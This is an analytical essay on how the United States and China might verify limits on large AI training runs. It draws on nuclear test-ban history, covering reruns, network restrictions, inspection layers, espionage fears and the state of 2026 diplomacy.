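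(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01.

Chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can change with the number of requests they are handling, which can slightly change the result. A tiny difference may change one word of an answer and therefore everything after it. In training, small differences can grow from step to step. An honest operator could therefore fail a check that requires results to match exactly.

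One way to make a rerun match the original computation is to fix the order of operations and record the random choices, though this slows the computation. Baker and colleagues outline ways to do this for inference. Another approach is to store the original results and check that the rerun comes close to them. Only the stored file has to match its hash exactly. Inspectors can also keep each rerun short, so that differences have less time to grow. Training methods in which sites do not wait for one another would also need a record of when each result arrived.

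These remedies make the objection manageable in principle, since a secret training run would replace whole blocks of declared work rather than alter the last digit. A clever operator might still design code or data to pass the comparison, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open research problem. Both governments would also have to trust the computers used for the reruns, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

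### Restricting the network instead

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that inspectors could make classification less important by dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still exchange text with users, but they could not easily train a model together.

Suppose each group may send one megabyte per second, enough for roughly 250,000 tokens of text. The adjustments for a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, so sending them once would take more than two days. The 4-bit rounding used in later versions of DiLoCo would cut that to about 14 hours. If each training step took ten seconds, the groups would then have to work alone for 5,000 steps between exchanges, ten times as many as in the 500-step DiLoCo setup.

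The limit would not stop a group from training a small model by itself, and better methods of distributed training would weaken it further. But inspectors would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, if inspectors had physical access and could make sure nobody added a cable.

### Six layers and the access they need

Baker and colleagues combine most of these measures in their six layers of verification.

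| Layer | What it requires | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Chips that both sides trust; insecure ones may need replacing | Basic versions are common, but they may not withstand a determined state |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables between chips | Mostly designs |
| Power meters and other physical sensors, with reruns | Sensors at the site and a trusted cluster that can use the operator's models and data | Sensors tested on single chips; site-wide metering only simulated |
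| Whistleblower programs | Ways for employees to report violations safely | Precedents exist |
| Interviews with staff | Access to employees | Precedents exist |
| National intelligence | No permission | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |

The layers that depend on people could start soonest, but their value is uncertain because a small, loyal team might keep a secret or lie successfully in interviews. The technical layers could provide stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers have built working versions and tried to defeat them. That work has begun, and in May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss reruns, physical sensors and related methods, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

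A meter on the main power supply is the least intrusive technical measure because it reveals the site's activity but not its models or data. Counting chips requires people to enter the building, though they don't need to see what the chips are running. Probes on individual chips reveal more and require far more equipment. Network taps handle all the traffic, including the operator's secrets, even if only hashes leave the site. Reruns are the most intrusive because the operator has to bring models, code and sometimes customers' data into a room with the other side's computers.

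National intelligence is the only layer that, like Vela, works without the other state's permission. The other layers are more like the control posts that the Geneva experts wanted in 1958, some of which would have been on Soviet soil. Another precedent is the 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under it, American inspectors stationed outside a missile factory in Votkinsk could X-ray containers large enough to hold a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah.

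The two governments would find it easier to agree on the number of reruns than it was to agree on the number of earthquake inspections, where the dispute was over three or seven. Inspectors can calculate how many reruns they need, and hundreds of extra reruns would use a negligible share of the site's computing time. Each government would still have to agree to let the other's equipment into its data centers.

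## Espionage, doubt and the time left to respond

Governments resist giving access to foreign inspectors and their instruments, which can learn far more than whether a state is complying with an agreement. States value remote sensing because it needs no access and usually reveals less. The Vela satellites revealed very little. Their bhangmeters could show the time and approximate yield of an explosion but nothing about the factory that built the bomb. Photographic satellites reveal much more, though a state can put a roof over what it wants to hide.

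### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary of their argument, each state needs to see enough of its rival to judge whether it is complying, but the same openness can expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The two sides can agree only if some level of openness is enough for the state doing the checking and still safe for the state being checked. That level is hardest to find when satellites cannot show whether a state is complying and inspectors have to enter buildings where people do both forbidden and permitted work.

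Vaynman and Tristan Volpe illustrate this with missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive, so a rival can count silos from space. Biotechnology is much harder to check. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no standing system of inspections. Daley points out that this is also due to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls, but the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

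Daley places AI data centers between these two cases. They resemble silos from outside because they are big, fixed and dependent on a few suppliers, but their operations are closer to those of fermenters, since the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The monitor would also learn from the answers how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power in an emergency, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

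### How fear of spying can feed on itself

Daley's example is an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. The agreement would not limit what either country could build, but it would give each warning of what the other was doing. Both might want that if they expected the race to continue and neither expected a small lead to last. If a lead could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to join.

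Even with a shared interest in warning, Daley expects trouble from a feedback loop:

1. A government fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data, so it restricts access.
2. The rival is left with more doubt about compliance.
3. Politicians and security agencies in the rival's capital use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

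AI could speed up this loop. Software that finds a forbidden training run in power records can also find other things in them, especially if analysts combine the records with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping data. The inspected government also has to consider what its rival may be able to extract from stored records in ten years. Daley concludes that a better monitor can make an agreement harder to reach.

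Daley's loop is possible but not inevitable. Better analysis reduces both the amount of data that the monitoring state needs and the amount that the other state can safely hand over. Agreement becomes harder only if the amount that is safe to hand over falls faster. In the test-ban talks, better seismology brought the two sides closer because it let the United States ask for fewer inspections. But seismic waves revealed little about the Soviet Union apart from its earthquakes and explosions. Records from data centers contain many more secrets, so the loop is more plausible for AI than for underground tests.

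### Separating proof from secrets

An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, is more optimistic. It points to techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without revealing the data. The United States and China could use them to check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets, whereas nuclear inspectors often had to look at sensitive things themselves.

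Narrow checks have worked before, even with human inspectors. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that X-ray checks outside American and Soviet missile factories kept a treaty going without trust.

Such a check needs what Daley calls filterability. The inspected state must be able to confirm for itself what the monitor collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on the monitor's promise to ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but Daley notes that nobody has shown this would work across a whole treaty, against a state trying to learn more.

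Repeated questions are one danger. Suppose a monitor may ask only whether a data center stayed below the limit last month. A yes or no gives away at most one bit of information. But if the monitor could choose a different limit each time, ten answers about the same month could narrow the total to one part in

2¹⁰ = 1,024

of the possible range. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the question. It would also have to fix how often monitors ask it, because a long series of answers could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments.

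These techniques also can only prove claims about the data that the operator supplies. An operator could give a valid proof about one data center while training the forbidden model in another. Narrow, auditable measurements are therefore a good way to address fears of spying at declared sites, and they could slow Daley's loop there. Finding hidden sites would still require satellites and other intelligence, which no treaty filter would restrict.

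### How much doubt is acceptable

No monitoring system would remove all doubt. Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification whose work Daley draws on, argues that what counts as adequate verification is not a purely technical question. Scientists can estimate the smallest violation the instruments would detect, how often they would raise false alarms and how much evasion would cost. Politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some use real uncertainty to get the result they already wanted.

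Daley's example is the muffling of underground tests. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would shake the ground much less than one packed tightly in rock. The gas would press on the walls too gently to crush them, so less of the energy would turn into seismic waves. Project Vela helped test the idea. In 1964 American scientists exploded a 5.3-kiloton bomb in a Mississippi salt dome, which left a cavity about 34 meters across. Two years later they exploded a 0.38-kiloton bomb inside the cavity, and the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than expected without the cavity.

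If a state could do the same with a five-kiloton bomb, the signal would look like that of a bomb of about 70 tons. But the cavity has to grow with the explosion. In deep salt, a common estimate of the radius needed is

*r* ≈ 25 meters × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3),

which gives 43 meters for five kilotons. The state would have to remove more than 700,000 tonnes of salt without anyone noticing, and then keep radioactive gas from leaking out. It could make the cavity with an earlier bomb instead, but seismographs might detect that one.

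Opponents of a comprehensive ban assumed favorable geology and a skilled, lucky cheater, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters pointed to the mining, the leaks and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but they could not decide which risk to accept from the physics alone.

Splitting a training run among many small data centers could become the AI version of this argument. Developers have so far demonstrated the technique mainly on small runs. An opponent of a treaty could assume that it works at any size and that no site would attract attention, while a supporter could assume the reverse. Daley expects similar fights over how large a run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Some objections will expose real defects, and others will be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering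 requirements. Daley proposes that experts trusted by both sides test agreed methods of cheating, disclose who paid for the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty even when the details have to stay secret.

Panda and McKeon warn governments against building verification around worst cases. They consider domestic and international politics, more than technology, the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and they expect the same for AI. The greater the possible harm, the harder it is for officials to stop thinking about the worst case, as with the fear of a Soviet first strike. Panda and McKeon see the same tendency in fears of a rogue superintelligence or of a rival that crosses some AI threshold first.

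The warning is sound, because a demand for certainty would rule out any treaty. But the acceptable risk depends on how much damage one undetected violation could do. A state that muffled one small nuclear test would have gained some data. If one hidden training run could produce a model capable of catastrophic harm, a one-in-four chance of missing it would be much harder to accept, and a government could object to that risk in good faith.

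Panda is also skeptical of the wider comparison. He and Christopher David LaRoche, a nuclear policy fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, criticized it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 and discussed it again in a podcast. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that the harder and more urgent task is to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison as a basis for policy, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. The comparison is still popular, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use it explicitly.

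That objection is most damaging to proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, because such an agency would have to track a technology that almost every industry uses. It is less damaging to the narrower claim that monitors can learn from how states checked whether others kept their promises. Panda and McKeon themselves treat verification as one of the areas where nuclear experience is useful for AI.

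### Acting before the model exists

In 1988 Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By that standard, detecting a nuclear test after it happens can be enough to verify a test ban. One test rarely changes the military balance, because the testing state still has to turn the results into a reliable weapon, build it in numbers and deploy it, which usually takes years. The monitoring country therefore loses little if its analysts need several weeks to study the debris.

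A training run produces something much closer to a finished product. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

200 × 8 ÷ 10 = 160 seconds.

Test data can be just as easy to copy, but a state cannot build a weapon from them without plutonium or enriched uranium. Running a model also requires hardware, though far less than training it. A single server with eight H100s could run this one. Restrictions on chips could still prevent a state from running millions of copies, so detection after the event would have some value. Such restrictions would do little against a state that needed only a few copies, for example to break into computer networks.

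Defenders of monitoring can reply that AI gives more warning. A large data center takes a year or two to build, in full view of satellites, and the training itself may take months. This reply is good if the cheater has to build a new site, but much weaker if a state already has large data centers doing permitted work, since the operator can switch them to a forbidden run.

The warning is then shorter than the run, because the first part of the run is legal. If the limit is *L*, the dangerous model needs *D*, and the site performs *S* operations per day, the time between breaking the limit and finishing the model is

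(*D* − *L*) ÷ *S*.

If training runs were limited to 10²⁷ FLOP and a model needed three times as much, a site with a million H100-equivalents, which performs about 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP per day in 8-bit arithmetic, would reach the limit after 15 days and finish 29 days later. In those 29 days the other government would have to notice the violation, decide that the evidence was good enough and get the run stopped. The White House panel on the 1979 flash took about seven months for the second step alone. Stopping the run late might not help much, because developers save copies during training, and a model 90 percent trained may be nearly as capable as a finished one.

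Satellites can therefore give early warning of new capacity, but warning of a new use for existing capacity would have to come from inside the data center. Daley wants chips to report on their use during a training run, and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. The parties would also agree in advance on escalating penalties, starting perhaps with stricter inspections or a loss of market access, so that they would not have to negotiate a response after the alarm.

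### Testing the methods together

Governments can do some of this work before they agree on a treaty, as they did with nuclear tests. The Group of Scientific Experts began meeting in Geneva in 1976. It had no power to negotiate a ban, and for much of its existence no negotiations were under way. It worked on how countries could share seismic records and produce a common list of events. In a two-month test in 1984, stations in more than 30 countries exchanged data. A third and larger trial, which began in 1995, became the prototype for the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

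The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was quicker and settled a more specific dispute. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither side had ratified it, and the United States had accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, using methods based largely on tests in Nevada. The rock there weakens the waves more than the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does, so the same bomb looked larger if it went off in Kazakhstan.

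In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan. The Americans favored measuring with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and electrical pulses measured how fast the cable shortened, which gave the yield. The experiment also gave both sides explosions of known size that they could use to correct their seismic estimates. The two countries signed a new verification protocol in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The protocol let the host install equipment to block signals that might reveal the bomb's design, an early example of what Daley calls filterability.

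An AI version could be fairly simple. Each country would train a model of an agreed size, perhaps with published code and data so that neither gave away a secret. The other country would estimate the computation used from satellite images, power meters and network taps, then compare its estimates with the true figure. In a second round, the host would try to disguise or hide the run. The results would show how inaccurate each method could be when someone was trying to defeat it. Single-chip experiments and Epoch AI's estimates for cooperative American companies cannot establish this.

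Such a test would probably be easier to arrange than the nuclear one, since it needs no bomb. It would still be awkward, because a power meter or network tap inside a data center could pick up more than the agreed run. The two countries could start with a small cluster built for the purpose.

Daley sees the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, but considers it an imperfect model for AI because it was slow and could rely on existing arms control institutions. Daley proposes short rounds of testing that would include chipmakers, cloud companies and AI laboratories as well as government agencies. These could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Panda and McKeon also want technical work to start now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange among verification experts.

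Researchers from the two countries have begun to write about this together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how to turn broad AI safety goals into specific, checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discuss how the two countries could do research that both would trust. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. The paper is a contribution to dialogue, closer to the Geneva discussions of 1958 than to the joint experiment in Nevada.

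### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but announced no limit on training. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that talks on AI guardrails at their leaders' May meeting in Beijing ended with nothing signed. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue.

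Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

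Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The new channel could help a later agreement by giving a government that saw something suspicious a quick way to ask about it, although, like the hotline, it would not verify anything.

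The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement would be even harder to check from a distance than a limit on training, because a satellite might record a missile launch but could not show whether a person or a program had ordered it.

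Meanwhile, American chip policy was moving away from the cooperation that counting chips would require. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under license but was ordering few while it tried to develop its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China does develop its own chips, monitors will learn less from foreign sales records about how many it has, and they will need production records from Chinese factories. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

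Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman's proposal depends on verification, because neither country would slow down without good evidence that the other was slowing down too. Salib's argument is about whether China would want a deal at all, and better sensors would not change that.

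AI companies and their employees had more specific plans. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

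Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. They could examine training methods and safety practices that satellites cannot observe, but they would need access that the United States and China are very unlikely to give each other's inspectors. The plan therefore has a fairly clear method for verifying what American companies do, but none yet for China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) welcomes the incident channel and outlines principles for legislation, including audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

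In an open letter quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies call on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.
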